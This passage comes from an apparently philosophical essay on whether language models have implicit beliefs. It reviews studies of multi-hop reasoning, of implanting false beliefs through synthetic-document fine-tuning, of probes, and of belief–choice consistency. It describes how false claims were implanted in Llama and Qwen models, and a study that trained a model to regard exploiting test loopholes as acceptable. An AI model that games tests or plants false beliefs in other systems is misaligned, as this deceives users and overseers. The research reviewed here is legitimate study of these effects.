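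The largest of these networks had 774 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so neither study shows what leading models can do. Results for large commercial models are harder to interpret, because their training text may have contained the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" without working out the year, because her name and the country's often appear together. They therefore dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

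Even a genuine success can have several causes. Balesni and colleagues mention an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found shortcuts operating alongside circuits that combine two facts. They also present results suggesting that larger models may need written steps less on real-world questions, though memorised answers could account for some of this. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it is unclear whether models break such questions into steps or have already encoded the combined relation.

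### Which of these would be implicit beliefs

The four views would classify a model's answer that Russ's spouse was born in Showing differently, depending on how it got there.

| How the model gets the answer | Core-belief view | Audi | Dispositionalism | Loose standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the combined fact in its weights | Explicit belief | Belief | Belief, if it also acts accordingly | Belief |
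| It combines the two facts in a single pass | Implicit belief | Disposition to believe | Belief, if it also acts accordingly unasked | Usually counts as belief |
| It needs to write out the steps | No belief, if the limit is ease | No belief yet | Mostly no belief | It "can work it out" |

Only the middle row describes a clear case of implicit belief. In the first row, the combined fact has its own entry, so it is explicit on the core-belief view even if the training text never stated it.

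The last row is a problem for anyone who measures implicit belief by the number of inferential steps. Russ's spouse's birthplace follows in one step from two stored facts, so by that measure GPT-4o believed the answer. Any person who had just learned both facts would find the question trivial, but without writing out its reasoning, GPT-4o did no better than a system with no information about Hay. This is another reason for a core-belief theorist to set the limit by how easy an inference is for the particular system.

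Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which complicates the dispositionalist's verdict. Such a model might book Russ's spouse a train to Showing although it could not have found the city in a single pass. It seems better to say that the model reliably forms the belief while writing than that it already had it. If the believer is the model together with its notes, it has many of the right dispositions. But the same reasoning would suggest that a woman who always has a pencil in her hand already believes that 17 × 24 = 408, which few people would accept.

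### Changing a fact and checking its consequences

Another way to test whether a model has stored a consequence separately or works it out each time is to change the fact it depends on. If the model works out the consequence, its answer should change too, but if it has stored the consequence, it may keep giving the old one.

Early model-editing methods looked for where the weights stored a single fact and overwrote it there. Researchers mostly tested whether the edited model could state the new fact or its simple logical implications. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used harder tests. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, some plausible and some absurd. These included claims that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F, and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

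They compared three methods. The first put the claim in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent technique that edits the weights directly. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. For this, they described a world in which the claim was true, had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

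None of the main tests of generality mentioned the claim. For the cake example, the tests included writing software for a smart oven, answering questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim better than the truth. Prompting and synthetic documents both changed the model's answers, though the most absurd claims had less effect on the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing only one aspect of the fact or one consequence.

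AlphaEdit's failure fits the idea that a model stores many consequences separately, though the technique might also have failed to change the original fact thoroughly. The success of synthetic documents calls for more caution because the descriptions of the invented worlds included some implications of each claim, so the documents may have stated the consequences that the tests asked about. A model that had read about heat-resistant gloves in 450°F kitchens would not need to infer that bakers wear them. Some consequences were more remote. For example, after training on the false law of gravity, the model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But one would have to search the documents to be sure they hadn't taught this too.

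Slocum and colleagues also challenged the new beliefs by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. The model often abandoned claims it had been given in the prompt, but it mostly kept those it had learned from synthetic documents unless they contradicted basic knowledge. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Even so, the model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is closer to Ellen's mixed view about Spanish nouns than to a settled belief.

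The contrast between prompting and training matters for the core-belief view because a system can draw consequences from a claim it only supposes. Someone who reads a novel in which Napoleon died in Paris can work out that, in the novel, he did not die on an island. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B acted on a false claim in its prompt without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it did so only 9% of the time. When it acted on a claim in the harder tests, it nearly always named the prompt as the source.

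They then trained the model on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in the prompt, and tested it on new claims. The model treated a new claim as its own knowledge 65% of the time after training on 100 claims, and 86% of the time after training on 10,000. It still held these beliefs less firmly under questioning than beliefs it acquired from training on documents about the one claim. So for p to be among a model's core beliefs, the model should reason from p, rely on it without attributing it to someone else, and keep doing so when challenged.

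A belief can pass such tests and still lack effects that researchers expected of it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploiting loopholes in tests as acceptable. The model then expressed this opinion, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate. Jose and Stastny next trained it to exploit loopholes in programming exercises. Such training can make a model behave badly in general, but telling the model in the prompt that the exploits were acceptable prevented this. The implanted opinion did not prevent it, and the model behaved worse than one without the opinion. Documents that created a new association, instead of overriding an old one, did steer later learning as intended.

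This is evidence that the opinion was shallow, as the title suggests, but it is not decisive. People's beliefs do not fully control what they learn from practice either. A man may sincerely believe that losing his temper at football means nothing and still become more short-tempered at home. An effect on later training also differs from a conclusion that follows from the model's beliefs.

### What a probe can miss or mistake

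Probes seem to avoid these doubts because they use a model's activations instead of its answers. Slocum and colleagues trained one to distinguish 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. Whether the models had been prompted or trained on synthetic documents, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. But the prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure. Perhaps the probe was detecting what the model assumed in that conversation rather than what it would revert to under pressure.

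In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones across many subjects. The probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training and on three of five about earlier events, which were the most plausible ones.

A model may still believe implanted claims even when a probe can separate them from real knowledge. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have relied on this difference. If so, separating the claims would be like noticing that someone learned a fact from a tabloid, which doesn't show whether she believes it.

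Probes can also find information that a model does not use. In Zhang and colleagues' small network, an observer could read the linking entity at the fifth layer even when the network answered incorrectly, and might have concluded that the network was halfway to the answer.

Failing to find a representation in a model is also weak evidence that it is absent. Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations in the middle layers into words the model is likely to produce. When the original Qwen model processed a false claim from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often than when the prompt contained no claim. After training on synthetic documents, they came up about as rarely as for a true claim. The model may have stopped representing the claim as false, or it may still have done so in a form those words don't capture.

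Training can also make a measure of belief less reliable. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt, which was almost exactly how they measured belief. Scores improved on some tests, but they point out that this training makes the scores harder to trust, because a model can learn to leave out the source of a claim without believing it any more firmly. The reward did not use the lens reading, so that reading is more independent evidence, though the same training might have changed it indirectly.

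### Whether stated beliefs predict choices

On a dispositional or interpretationist view, one should look for a pattern across many responses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could predict both what a model says and what it chooses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had scored higher.

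For each case, they asked for 16 responses in separate prompts. Three were about probability, such as giving a number between 0 and 1. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient, or whether to accept a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has probability q should expect to gain qr − (1 − q) points from the bet, which is positive if q is greater than 1/(r + 1). If r is 4, she should accept if she thinks the event is more than 20% likely.

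Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision j, they supposed that

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The formula requires a model to become more likely to say yes as its degree of belief rises, and αⱼ and βⱼ together set the point at which yes and no are equally likely. They estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. If a model's answers had nothing to do with one another, this would fail.

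For the most capable models, the formula's predictions correctly ranked pairs of cases with different outcomes about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the responses. They remained accurate for kinds of decision and fields that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other responses combined.

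Weaker models were much less consistent. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This could be like a person's dislike of gambling, and does not by itself show that the models had no beliefs. Such effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder show in detail.

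These findings indicate that capable models' stated probabilities are connected to what they would choose, at least in decisions of this kind. They are less informative about implicit belief, because every prompt contained the full description of the case and raised the question in some form. A model could have formed its judgment afresh 16 times and reached much the same result each time. Audi could call that a stable disposition to believe. A dispositionalist would need evidence from tasks that did not raise the question, such as whether a model asked only to summarise a patient's notes gives more space to signs of kidney disease.

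The method also doesn't show what happens inside the model. A simple formula that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would pass the test perfectly. An interpretationist may accept that the formula has a very limited belief, or may want to see a wider range of behaviour first. A representationalist will want to know whether some state inside the model plays the role of z, a question Smolin and Wilder deliberately do not try to answer.

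One experiment bears on when a model forms a belief. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned in writing about the same case five separate times, and were asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. One chain of thought might lead the model to suspect a player and another to trust him, although the weights and the transcript of the game were identical. Answers that followed different reasoning were still somewhat correlated, so the weights and the case had already made some judgments more likely than others. But the model often reached the particular degree of belief it then acted on only by writing out its reasoning.
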